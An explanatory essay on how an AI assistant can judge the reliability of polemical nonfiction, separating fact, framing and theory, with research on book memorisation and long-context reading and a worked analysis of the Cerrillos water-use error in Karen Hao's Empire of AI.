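# How AI Assistants Should Judge Polemical Nonfiction When a User Asks for a Verdict

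## The request, the kind of book and the three layers to be judged

In polemical nonfiction, an author argues for one side of a live public dispute in a book presented as factual. Such books come from the left and the right, and they fill much of the politics and current-affairs shelf. Readers who want to know whether to trust one used to ask a teacher, a librarian or a well-read friend. Many now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

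In an invented case, a woman is halfway through *Sold Downstream*, an account of what happened after a city sold its water company to private investors. The author opposes the sale and admits it on the first page. The woman asks an AI assistant, "Is this book reliable?"

She could be asking any of four questions. She may want to know whether the facts are right, perhaps because she wants to copy a figure into a letter to her council. She may want to know whether the picture is fair, because she suspects she is getting half the story. She may be asking whether the theory is sound, and private ownership really does affect water as the author thinks. Or she may have two hundred pages left and want to know whether the book is worth reading. The same book can earn a yes on one question and a no on another. For example, a book with a flawed theory may contain interviews that nobody else has done,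 while a careful one may offer nothing new.

The assistant's verdict is its overall answer on how far, and for what purposes, a reader can rely on the book. The purposes matter most here, because a bare yes or no omits them and leaves the reader to guess which of her possible questions the assistant has answered.

### Why a thesis is not a defect

Most historians would not mark *Sold Downstream* down simply because its author has taken a side. The *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) from the American Historical Association, the main professional body for historians in the United States, says that practising history with integrity "does not mean having no point of view". It explains that every history gives a limited perspective, because the record of the past is fragmentary and everyone brings interests and experiences to the questions they ask of it. It also tells historians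 not to misrepresent their sources or omit evidence that runs against their own interpretation. By that standard, the author is free to want the sale reversed as long as she doesn't hide the year in which bills fell.

The historian Thomas Haskell made a similar point by separating neutrality from objectivity, two words that people tend to use interchangeably. In a passage quoted in Books and Culture, he describes objectivity as an "ascetic self-discipline" that enables a person to take in bad news, drop a pleasing interpretation that fails elementary tests of evidence, and enter sympathetically into a rival's view even when it is repugnant. A committed author can do all of that, and readers can see it when she concedes a figure that hurts her argument or states her opponents' case in terms they would accept.

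The suspicion is still partly justified. The Association's standards are a code for professional historians, and many polemics are by journalists, campaigners and politicians who never agreed to follow it. Someone who wants to win also has a motive to choose evidence selectively. The thesis is therefore a good reason to look closely at the author's selection of evidence, but it is no evidence of whether the figure on page 90 is right.

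### Fact, framing and theory

A documented fact is a statement in the book that a record, dataset or witness could show to be true or false. An example from *Sold Downstream* might be "Between 2006 and 2016 the company raised the average household bill by 41 percent." The company's old price lists would show whether this is true. If they showed a rise of 14 percent, the sentence would be false but would still count as a documented fact in this sense. People can also disagree about documented facts. The American Historical Association notes that historians sometimes differ vehemently even over the basic facts of what happened.

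Framing is what the author selects, omits, compares and emphasises, and the words she uses to do it. An example is "While pensioners rationed their baths, the directors toasted another record dividend." Parts of this sentence can be checked, such as whether the dividend was a record, which a ledger will show. But most of the sentence's effect comes from "while" and "toasted", which no ledger can confirm or refute. It would also be framing if the author never mentioned that the next city kept its water company in public hands and raised bills by 39 percent over the same ten years.

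Strong language can be fair. In *Objectivity and Neutrality*, Porpora (2015) asks whether it is most objective to say that six million Jews lost their lives, were killed, or were systematically murdered in the Holocaust, a question that goes back to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. All three statements are true. "Lost their lives" sounds the most detached but leaves out the most, since people also lose their lives in earthquakes. An assistant that graded wording by how calm it sounds would rate the least informative statement highest.

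An interpretive theory is the general explanation or moral account that the author says the facts support, such as "Private owners will always bleed a public service for their shareholders." No single record could settle that claim. Judging it requires comparing other cities, considering rival explanations such as old pipes or a drought, and, for its moral complaint, arguing about what a water company owes its customers. Authors seldom separate fact, framing and theory, and sorting them in a real book, such as Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), takes some care.

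Separating the three layers is useful because each can be wrong while the others are right. Even if the 41 percent is exactly right, the theory may be weak, because the publicly owned company next door raised its bills by nearly as much. If the author swapped two digits and the true figure is 14, the reader who copied 41 into her letter will be embarrassed, but the theory could still be well supported if twenty other privatisations bear it out. And an author can get her numbers and theory right and still treat the directors unfairly.

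A real case shows the extent and limits of this separation. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, a media entrepreneur, published *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI reshapes reality. Within days The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the parts the newspaper examined. Rosenbaum, who had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research and editing, accepted responsibility and said the errors did not diminish the larger questions the book raises.

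Fake quotations do not refute a warning that AI produces convincing falsehoods; if anything, they illustrate it. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher to whom Rosenbaum had attributed words he never used, told the newspaper that the ideas were "concordant with my work". But Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that the two quotations under her name were not in her book "and they are also wrong". Rosenbaum had used them in a chapter on teenagers to support a claim about emotion and truth. The claim can remain true without an expert's authority behind it, but the reader has less reason to believe it. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), his account of the affair for Fortune, reports that the count eventually reached 26 quotations, which gives readers reason to check the rest.

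A single error can leave a book's thesis largely intact. In *Designer Science*, a history of the intelligent design movement in America, C.W. Howell mistook a passage in a court ruling for the words of Michael Behe, one of the movement's proponents. New York University Press pulled every copy, according to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* (2026). Young (2026), in *Publisher recalls book that misquotes Michael Behe*, considered the error minor and would have issued a correction notice. Howell's thesis is that intelligent design fed a wider scepticism among American conservatives, which has since surfaced in antivaccine movements and climate denial. One misattributed sentence does little to weaken that thesis. An assistant that told a user only that the publisher had withdrawn the book over a false quotation would be accurate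 but badly misleading.

### What a publisher's name is worth

A respected imprint is a poor guide to whether a book's facts are right, because book publishers mostly do not check them. Paul Bogaards, for many years a senior publicity executive at Knopf, told New York Magazine for its May 2026 article *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren’t Remotely Ready for AI* that publishers have no contractual obligation to fact-check. Authors who want a checker usually pay for one themselves, at $7,000 to $10,000 a book or more. The article also describes a senior editor who found so many errors in manuscripts that she or he raised the matter with the company. The editor was repeatedly told that hiring a checker would shift responsibility from the author to the publisher, which gives publishers a reason not to check.

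Book contracts explicitly make the author responsible for accuracy. An experienced editor told The New World (2026), in *How the publishing industry failed Jason Arday*, that authors sign a warranty that everything in the book is correct, and that adult nonfiction is not fact-checked by default. Publishers Weekly's *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (2024) described the same hands-off approach two years earlier, when critics were attacking the political bestseller *White Rural Rage*, so the practice is neither new nor specific to AI.

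Most of this evidence comes from interviews, many of them anonymous, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. But the accounts are consistent, including those from Britain. In The Bookseller's *Carelessness rife in UK publishing fact-checking as concerns grow over workloads*, one editor estimated that they had fact-checked perhaps ten books in nearly a decade with the same team, and thought even that number was high. Another had spot-checked about a tenth of the facts in scholarly books at a small press, then moved to a larger house that expected editors to trust eminent authors totally. A third remembered an author who insisted on keeping a disproven theory of how the Moon formed. The publisher gave way to spare the author's feelings, and the book won an award.

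Some authors do better. Naomi Klein, who writes polemics, told the trade magazine that she pays for magazine-style checking out of her advances and hires three graduate students to do it. She said that lawyers read a manuscript to prevent lawsuits, while checkers read it for accuracy. Even paid checking can miss errors. Three fact-checkers worked on Johann Hari's *Magic Pill*, a book about weight-loss drugs, and false claims about the journalist Jay Rayner still reached print.

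University presses are the main institutional exception. Manchester University Press told The Bookseller that outside experts read all its books, including those for general readers, first as proposals and again as manuscripts. That must make errors less likely to reach print, but New York University Press still published Howell's misreading.

*The Future of Truth* had nearly everything a cautious buyer might look for. It had a foreword by Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner, and jacket praise from the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Rosenbaum counts more than 400 citations, five editorial rounds and over 4,000 tracked changes. His editors and proofreaders caught obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some of the ones that read smoothly. New York Magazine named Simon & Schuster as the publisher, but the New York Times reported that an imprint of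 BenBella Books had published the book and Simon & Schuster had only distributed it, so a buyer who trusted the Simon & Schuster name was relying on a company that had not edited the book.

When a book turns out to be inaccurate, it can be hard to find anyone who thinks checking it was their job. After a months-long newspaper investigation cast doubt on the memoir *The Salt Path*, a publisher and an agent each wanted the other to vouch for the author, according to The Bookseller's *Should publishers take the high road on fact-checking*.

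### Where an assistant's answer can come from

An assistant has three ways of getting information about a book. It can rely on what the model learned from its training text, which may include reviews, interviews with the author and possibly some of the book. It can search the web. Or it can read text that the user pastes in or uploads. These sources would give it different information about Rosenbaum's book. Training data that stopped in early May 2026 could include the advance praise and none of the corrections. A web search would bring up the corrections. The uploaded first edition contains the fake quotations, with nothing to distinguish them from the real ones.

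Answers from training are weakest on the narrow, disputed topics that polemics tend to cover. Aaron Ross Powell, an essayist, tested chatbots on Buddhist philosophy because he knows the subject well. They answered basic questions well, but on more advanced ones they stated minority positions as if they were settled. Powell's explanation is that a model has fewer sources to draw on for narrow topics, and those sources are more likely to disagree. He adds that an early mistake becomes part of the conversation and shapes later answers. This was one person's test of older systems, and models have improved a great deal since. But his reasons still apply to a recent book on a bitter dispute, when little may have been written about it beyond a few reviews by people who had already taken a side.

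Two ideas from outside AI, source criticism and lateral reading, help in judging such a book. Source criticism is the set of methods historians use to judge where a document comes from and how far to believe it. It owes much to the German historian Leopold von Ranke, who in 1824 devoted a separate volume to the reliability of earlier historians. Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it to find out what others say about it. The *Times* did this when it asked the technology journalist Kara Swisher about a quotation that Rosenbaum had attributed to her, and she replied that she had never said it.

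An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it calls a hundred figures "almost certainly correct", only a few should be wrong. An assistant that has seen two reviews of *Sold Downstream* but neither the book nor the price lists should not use those words about the 41 percent figure.

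## What an assistant knows about a book it is asked to judge

An assistant can talk fluently about *Sold Downstream* without having seen a page of it. A model trained on a couple of dozen reviews, interviews and hostile columns can name the villains, repeat the 41 percent figure and describe the author's tone. Someone who had finished the book would say much the same, so the woman who asked cannot tell from the answer whether the assistant has seen the book itself or only coverage of it.

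An assistant that has the text of a book can search every sentence and endnote. It may also have memorised parts of the book during training, which means it can reproduce them almost word for word without a copy.

How much an assistant needs the book's text depends on what the user wants judged. If the book claims that bills rose by 41 percent, the text shows that the author wrote that figure, which years she meant and what she cites, but not whether the figure is right. The text matters most for judging framing, because nobody can tell from ten quotations what the other 300 pages leave out. An assistant can judge the book's theory fairly well from reviews, because reviewers like to argue about theory, but it will be judging the theory as critics describe it.

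### How much of a book a model has memorised

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download for memorised passages from 200 books. They took the books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They split each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models work with), starting a new passage every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, about 38 words, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

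One in a thousand is a high bar. A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would produce all 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). The researchers also ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, its likeliest passage had odds of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Most of the 200 books barely registered. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model that had memorised the most, the recoverable share was usually under 2 percent. The same model held 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book. The results for six works of social and political argument, as percentages of each book's text, fall in between:

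| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek V1 67B |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stuart Mill, *On Liberty* | 90.8 | 80.5 | 9.5 |
| Howard Zinn, *A People's History of the United States* | 26.3 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| James Baldwin, *Notes of a Native Son* | 16.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Steven Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
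| George Tyler, *Billionaire Democracy* | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Zinn's left-wing history is among the best-known polemics in America, but even the model that had memorized the most of it could reproduce only about a quarter of its text. A DeepSeek model of similar size could reproduce almost none of it.

These percentages probably understate what the models have stored. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to continue instead of 50, the recoverable share rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80. But the percentages may greatly overstate what an assistant can draw on in conversation. A user who asks whether a book is reliable doesn't type in a passage for the model to continue, and the experiments did not measure how much memorised text appears in an ordinary answer.

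Commercial systems can also memorize nearly whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 13 works of fiction, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. On other books, most attempts recovered 10 percent or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four and could produce quite different results.

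The failures to reproduce text are more revealing for anyone who wants a verdict on a book. GPT-4.1 reproduced no qualifying passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it did write a scene with the right characters, setting and enemy. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that, across all the books and systems, text that was not the author's still copied the author's plot, themes and names. They looked at only a few samples and warn against strong conclusions. With a polemic, the equivalent would be a paragraph in the author's style containing a plausible percentage that is not in the book.

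### Why famous books stick

Repetition explains much of the difference. A famous book appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in the essays and web pages that quote it. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested came from four companies, yet all seven had memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that are widely quoted online. *On Liberty* is out of copyright, so anyone may legally copy it, which probably helps explain its 91 percent. An author's fame doesn't guarantee memorisation. The researchers recovered 14 percent of Coates's essays on the Obama years from Llama 3.1 70B but none of his memoir, *The Beautiful Struggle*. Larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones, and developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data.

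A new book has had no time to be widely copied, and a model cannot have memorised one published after its training ended. But users tend to ask about a polemic while it is new and people are arguing about it.

A model that can recite a line from a book may not have trained on the book. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete several passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Coates was quoting those passages from other sources, including the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A model could also learn a book's lines from reviews. Critics quote a polemic's most outrageous sentences and skip the careful ones, so a model that learned about the book mainly from reviews probably represents it as more extreme than it is.

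The assistant also cannot determine from memory whether it was trained on the book. It has no list of its training data, which may include passages it cannot recite.

### When the assistant has the whole text

Supplying the text usually helps. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 literary classics, both from memory and with the full text. The summaries from the full text were better on average. The summaries from memory did better in most comparisons for *Ulysses* and in some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which at nearly half a million words filled much of the space the models had for input.

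This does not show that an assistant should ever prefer memory. The same two models judged which summary was more complete without seeing the book, so an invented episode could have counted in a summary's favour. The researchers read some of the summaries for the most surprising books and generally agreed with the judges. Still, all 25 works are so famous that the models had plenty to remember, and they would remember much less about a recent polemic.

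Spotting mistakes in a summary is closer to what a user needs, because people often ask whether a reviewer has described a book fairly. *LongNovel* (2026) tested this by giving models long stretches of fiction with summaries, half of them faulty, and scoring the models so that guessing would earn 0.5. With 100,000 tokens of fiction (about 75,000 English words), DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.83, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67. Each score rests on 100 summaries, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In some of the errors, a model marked an accurate summary as wrong because it used different words from the novel. An assistant that made this mistake with a book review would wrongly accuse the reviewer of misrepresenting the book.

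Researchers disagree about how much length alone hurts a model's understanding of a book. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of a novel beyond 64,000 tokens, or somewhat under 50,000 words. Many polemics are longer. In *LongNovel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got worse as the text grew, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000. Length evidently doesn't limit all models equally, and current models may do better still.

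The kind of question also matters. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave eight models whole novels, most of them too recent to have been in the training data, and asked 814 questions, each about a particular part of a book. The models did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about events, and worse on fine details than on central themes. A reader who wants to copy a figure from a book into a letter needs those details.

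Models can be good at finding the passage that supports an interpretation. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) removed quotations from literary criticism and asked models to find them in the novels. On 40 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 and a human expert found 22. The expert took about 12 minutes per example and the model took 45 seconds. The model's lead is small, but a model that can do this should be useful for tracing a critic's complaint back to the page that prompted it.

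### What novels leave unknown about polemics

All these tests used literature, nearly all of it fiction. So did earlier ones such as FABLES, a 2024 test in which people who had read the novels marked unfaithful statements in summaries of them. Fiction.liveBench, whose results the research group Epoch AI publishes, consists of 36 questions about 30 stories. Deng and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to other kinds of text, but the 16 books they used were all novels. *LongNovel* says its findings still need to be tested on texts other than novels.

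A polemic may be easier than a novel because its author usually states the thesis outright and repeats it, while a novelist leaves readers to work out what is going on from dialogue and events. But a polemicist may spend six pages putting her opponents' case before attacking it, and a careless summary could attribute that case to her. She may also make a sweeping claim in chapter 2 and qualify it in chapter 9. None of these tests measures whether a model handles either problem correctly.

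The nearest evidence comes from professional documents such as engineering plans and financial reports. *XL-DocBench* (2026) contains 1,519 questions about documents of up to 2,303 pages, and current systems still struggled with them. Another study of such documents, *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), lists ignored footnotes, ignored exclusions and superseded evidence among the recurring failures. Its benchmark kept only tasks that at least two leading models had failed, so it can't show how often these failures happen. Overlooking a note would seriously damage a verdict on *Sold Downstream* if, say, an endnote explained that the 41 percent excluded a government rebate.

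A book's reputation might also affect how an assistant reads it. If every reviewer says that the author ignores drought, the assistant may overlook the two pages on drought in the file it has just received. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a way to study this sort of problem in shorter documents by replacing real details with fictitious ones and comparing how a model reasons about the familiar and unfamiliar versions. Nobody appears to have done this with a whole polemic.

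### Which edition

Suppose the hardback of *Sold Downstream* says 41 percent, critics find that the true figure is 14 percent, and the paperback corrects it without noting the change. An assistant that relies on the reviews will warn a paperback reader about an error that isn't in her copy. One that has the paperback text may assure someone with the hardback that the book says 14 percent, when that copy says 41.

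Some books are corrected after publication. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, for example, has a corrected edition. Corrections do not change the printed copies people already own, so anyone who bought *The Future of Truth* in its first week still has a copy with the invented quotations.

An assistant probably remembers the first edition of a book best, since most reviews appear when a book first comes out. It may also remember little of what distinguishes one printing from another. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost completely, but not the editor's foreword or an appendix in the copy they used. The novel's text is in every edition, but a foreword or a corrected sentence may be in only one.

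### What to ask for and what to disclose

The assistant should find out which edition the user has whenever the answer could depend on it. The year and format may be enough. If not, the user can send a photograph of the copyright page, which often gives the printing as well as the edition. A user who only wants to know whether the book is worth reading doesn't need to be asked about printings.

Next, the assistant should try to get the relevant text. For a single claim, a photograph of the page and its endnote will often do, and some authors and publishers put their notes online. If the user uploads the whole book, the assistant should find the passage, check the pages around it and quote it with a page number so the user can check it. Cutting the book into small pieces and checking them separately is risky. In *LongNovel*, that method left GPT-5.2 about as accurate as before at 64,000 tokens,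 but it lowered the older DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. An assistant's explanation of its answer needs checking too. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, 2024) found that models often gave inaccurate reasons even when they correctly judged whether a claim about a novel was true.

Finally, the assistant should tell the user what it did and didn't consult. For *Sold Downstream*, it might write, "I haven't seen the text of this book. I'm relying on two reviews of the hardback, and neither explains how the author calculated the 41 percent." If the user had pasted in chapter 4, the assistant should say that it has seen that chapter but not the notes at the back. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is not a substitute, because it would apply equally to an assistant that had the full text.

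## Sorting a book's statements into fact, framing and theory

An assistant with the right page in front of it still can't check that page as a whole, because a paragraph of polemic makes several claims at once and they need different kinds of evidence. Suppose the author of *Sold Downstream* writes, "They put up bills by 41 percent to fatten the dividend, and the poorest paid most." The assistant can sort the sentence in four steps:

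1. Split it into single claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The company raised bills by 41 percent. It did so in order to pay a bigger dividend. The poorest customers paid most.
2. Give each claim back the context it lost. "They" are the directors, and the 41 percent is the rise in the average household bill between 2006 and 2016. "Paid most" could mean the most money or the largest share of income, and the surrounding pages may settle which.
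3. Label each claim by layer. The 41 percent is a documented fact, and "fatten" is framing. The motive is a claim about cause, which board minutes might confirm or refute.
4. Mark the claims that the thesis depends on. If the author's thesis is that private owners bleed public services, the motive matters more to it than the exact percentage.

### What fact-checking software can split

Researchers who build automated fact-checkers call the splitting step claim decomposition. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made it popular. It broke model-written biographies into short statements, each containing one piece of information, then measured the share that Wikipedia supported. Short statements often lose their meaning out of context ("He won it twice"), so Google DeepMind's SAFE, from 2024, rewrote each one to stand alone before searching the web for evidence. VeriScore,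 from the same year, extracted only verifiable claims.

Biographies consist largely of dates, jobs and prizes, which are easier to check than interpretations. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied one-sentence claims that a model had written about call-centre conversations, such as that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a particular dentist. Without guidance, two people judging whether the claims were factual reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement rose to 0.58 when the researchers had them break each claim into words and phrases, separate concrete words such as "plan" from interpretive ones such as "frustration", and check separately how the parts were related.

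It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way. They removed 53 claims about a relation, such as what caused a choice, and 31 about feelings. In one conversation, a customer who was moving home said she was happy with her new plan's coverage. Some judges thought she had chosen the plan for its coverage, while others thought the move was the more likely cause.

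An assistant judging a polemic can't remove such claims, because they make up most of the argument. There is no obvious reason to expect people to agree more easily about the causes of a water shortage than about why someone bought dental cover, although call-centre conversations are very different from political books.

Splitting a passage into separate claims can also lose its argument. "The city sold the company in 2006, and bills rose by 41 percent" yields two claims that may both be true. Most readers will also infer that the sale caused the rise, so the assistant has to add that claim itself. Scoring a chapter by its percentage of correct details can hide a serious error. A chapter with 99 correct details and one wrong number would score 99 percent, even if the whole chapter depended on that number.

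### One paragraph of *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a critical history of OpenAI and the industry around it. Its chapter "Plundered Earth" describes a data centre that Google proposed in 2019 for Cerrillos, a municipality on the edge of Santiago in Chile, and the residents' group, MOSACAT, that fought it. The table sorts some of the claims in one paragraph of the first edition. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, by the blogger Andy Masley (2025), quotes that paragraph in full.

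| Claim | Layer | Context to restore | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's filing ran to 347 pages | Fact | None | Nothing |
| The data centre planned to use 169 litres of drinking water a second | Fact | Whether this is an average or a maximum | The comparison with residents |
| It could use over 1,000 times as much water as the 88,000 residents | Fact | Over a year, counting household use only | Much of the case on Chile |
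| It would draw on Cerrillos's public water source | Fact | Whether that means the mains or the groundwater | The charge that Google would take residents' water |
| The approval process was largely a rubber stamp | Framing, partly checkable | What officials asked and decided | The charge of weak oversight |
| Chile was nine years into a devastating megadrought | Fact, with a judgement in "devastating" | Which region and years | How much the water mattered |

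The table leaves out the theory because the paragraph doesn't contain it. Hao builds it over the whole chapter, first describing what colonial powers took from the region, then presenting the data centre as more of the same. An assistant given only this page would find no theory to label, even though Hao uses the page to support one.

The claim about the public water source needs context. According to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court in Santiago that ruled on the project, Google's local subsidiary planned to pump groundwater from three wells on its own site, for which it held the rights. In a filing the court quotes, the company called this raw water and allowed for a plant to treat its minerals. Rüsberg (2026) notes in *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests* that Cerrillos sits above an aquifer that supplies local communities.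 The wells and the taps may therefore share a source, but a reader who pictures Google connecting to the town's mains is mistaken, and Hao's later corrections do not address this.

### The factor of a thousand

Hao gave her arithmetic in an endnote, so anyone can repeat it:

169 litres a second × 31,536,000 seconds = 5,329,584,000 litres a year

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 litres used by residents in 2019 ≈ 1,045

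Both sums are right. Dividing the residents' water among the residents exposes the error:

5,097,946 litres ÷ 365 days ÷ 88,000 people ≈ 0.16 litres per person per day

That is less than a glass of water per person for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing. Masley made this check and pointed out that adults need to drink at least ten times as much to stay alive, and that the average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day from the public supply. He guessed that someone had recorded cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each, as litres.

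Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake and published a correction that December. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, or about 159 litres each per day, so the ratio of the data centre's water use to theirs fell from 1,045 to 1.045. Hao now writes that the data centre could use more water in a year than the entire population of Cerrillos.

Checking the endnote against its source would not have caught this error, because the source, the local water service's reply to a freedom-of-information request, gave the wrong unit. In a comment under Masley's post, Hao explained that the numbers had "initially seemed strange" to her. Her Chilean collaborator asked the water service whether it had confused the units, but got no answer. They then consulted journalists and organisations in Chile that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the figure.

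Those sources may have been repeating the same mistake. *Los costos de estar conectados*, an undated article by Vallejos Calderón in a University of Chile magazine, claimed that the data centre at full capacity would use in 24 hours what the homes of Cerrillos use in a year. With the correct units, it would take about 349 days. The latest events the article mentions are from 2022, so it seems to predate Hao's book. An assistant that treated it as independent confirmation of the 1,000-fold claim would have been badly misled, but it could have caught the error without another source by calculating the use per resident.

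### Withdrawn or consumed

Hao's other correction concerns a global estimate. In the first edition she wrote that AI demand could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, and credited researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Masley quotes their paper to show that this range, equal to 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, is their estimate for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source. They put consumption, the portion that does not go back, mainly because it evaporates, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, so Hao's figure for consumption was about 11 times too high.

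Hao changed "consume" to "use" and "fresh" to "predominantly fresh", and added that the total includes water for generating electricity. This fixed a factual error, since the researchers give a separate number for consumption. She still leads with the larger number, which is a choice of framing. Her reason, as she told The Intercept, is that water can leave a data centre hotter and more polluted than it went in, and may not be safe to return to the environment. Masley replies that most of the withdrawn water only passes through power stations, and that consumption is the main concern for most regions. A reader needs both numbers to judge between the two views.

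The original paragraph could also easily lead a reader to think that the whole global total was drinkable water, though Hao never wrote that. She stressed that data centres often need "potable—yes, potable—water" for cooling, and gave the global total two sentences later. Masley estimates that only about 3 percent of that total would be drinkable.

### Maximum or expected use

Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 litres a second. Masley objects that this was a maximum, which companies set high enough to cover the hottest days with every server running. He says Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same permitted maximum and used about 20 percent of it. On that basis he estimates that the Cerrillos centre would have raised demand by 3 percent on the municipal water system, which serves about 650,000 people.

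A critic's numbers need checking too. Masley converts 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year, but the correct figure is 1.39 billion, which makes the increase 2.6 percent. That error hardly matters, but his reliance on a single site in another country is a bigger problem for the estimate.

Hao gives two reasons for keeping the full figure. First, the centre was only a proposal, and researchers have not agreed how much to reduce the figure in such cases, so any reduction would be speculation, whereas "could use" is accurate. Second, companies can ask for more water later. Amazon asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the authorised water use of three existing data centres by 48 percent, citing climate change.

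Official documents show that 169 litres a second was the most Google planned to use, and that it was below the limit of the company's water rights. In a letter from February 2020, Ríos Ríos (2020), the regional director of Chile's water authority, wrote that the company had rights to 228 litres a second and planned to use 169. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental describes 169 as the maximum flow in the company's own 30-year model of the aquifer. The court also held that officials should have assessed the worst case, including the effects of climate change, because the aquifer was so vulnerable. Hao's number was therefore the right one for deciding whether to approve the project.

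The stated maximum is a poor guide to typical use, because the data centre would exceed the residents' use only if it ran at its maximum flow almost constantly all year. Hao is right that nobody knows how much to discount that figure, but she could have avoided guessing by adding "at its stated maximum" to the sentence.

### What the correction does to the empire theory

In an extract on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, Hao calls empire the only "metaphor" she has found that captures what the leading AI companies are. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* instead presents the parallel as a structural comparison. The difference affects how to judge the parallel, because a metaphor can be apt even if many details don't match, while a structural comparison fails if the important parts differ.

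In an interview with The Intercept, Hao described four parallels between AI companies and empires. She said the companies take resources that are not theirs, underpay the workers who label their data, control research by employing or funding most researchers, and claim a moral mission against an evil rival. The example of water in Cerrillos, Chile, bears only on the first parallel, which she illustrated with copyrighted work and private data instead. The book's theory could therefore survive without the Cerrillos example, though the chapter depends on it much more.

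Masley thinks the chapter fails. He argues that if a data centre is an ordinary trade that brings a country taxable industry without harming anyone's access to water, then the chapter's central story about continuing colonialism is false. A milder critic, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, respects Hao and agrees that the industry has done things that deserve blame, but denies that wasting water is one of them. Someone who takes that view can reject Hao's claim about water and accept the rest of her case.

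Hao told The Intercept that the corrected comparison is "already substantially bad". In her reply to Masley, she attributed most of their disagreement to philosophical differences. In a WIRED article that Undark republished, Molly Taft also treats it as serious when a project requests more water than a city's residents use during a long drought. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told her that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis in the United States but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Central Chile is one of those places, and officials had closed this aquifer to new water rights before they approved the project.

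Cerrillos has a second role in Hao's argument, which the ratio doesn't affect. She told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that the empire analogy fits because empires seem inevitable but always fall when people revolt, and she offered the town as an example. Its residents did get results. The company applied to switch to air cooling in 2022, the court sent the project's approval back for reassessment in 2024, and in June 2026 Rüsberg reported that the data centre had still not been built. A sceptic could object that the residents got these results through the permit system, and that colonies have seldom defeated empires that way.

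The correction removes the chapter's best evidence that a company planned to take water on an enormous scale. Anyone who accepted the empire theory mainly because of that figure now has much less reason to accept it. But the correction does not refute the theory, which also rests on claims about labour, consent and power that data on water use cannot settle.

### Claims that belong to more than one layer

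Authors often state causal claims as if they were established facts. In her pages on Uruguay, Hao writes that fertiliser from industrial farms "causes unusually high rates of cancer". That clause contains three claims: the farms use a lot of fertiliser, cancer rates are unusually high, and the fertiliser is responsible. An assistant could check the first against trade statistics and the second against a cancer registry, but the third would take a study that ruled out smoking, age and other causes. An assistant that confirmed only the first two would be wrong to mark the whole clause as verified.

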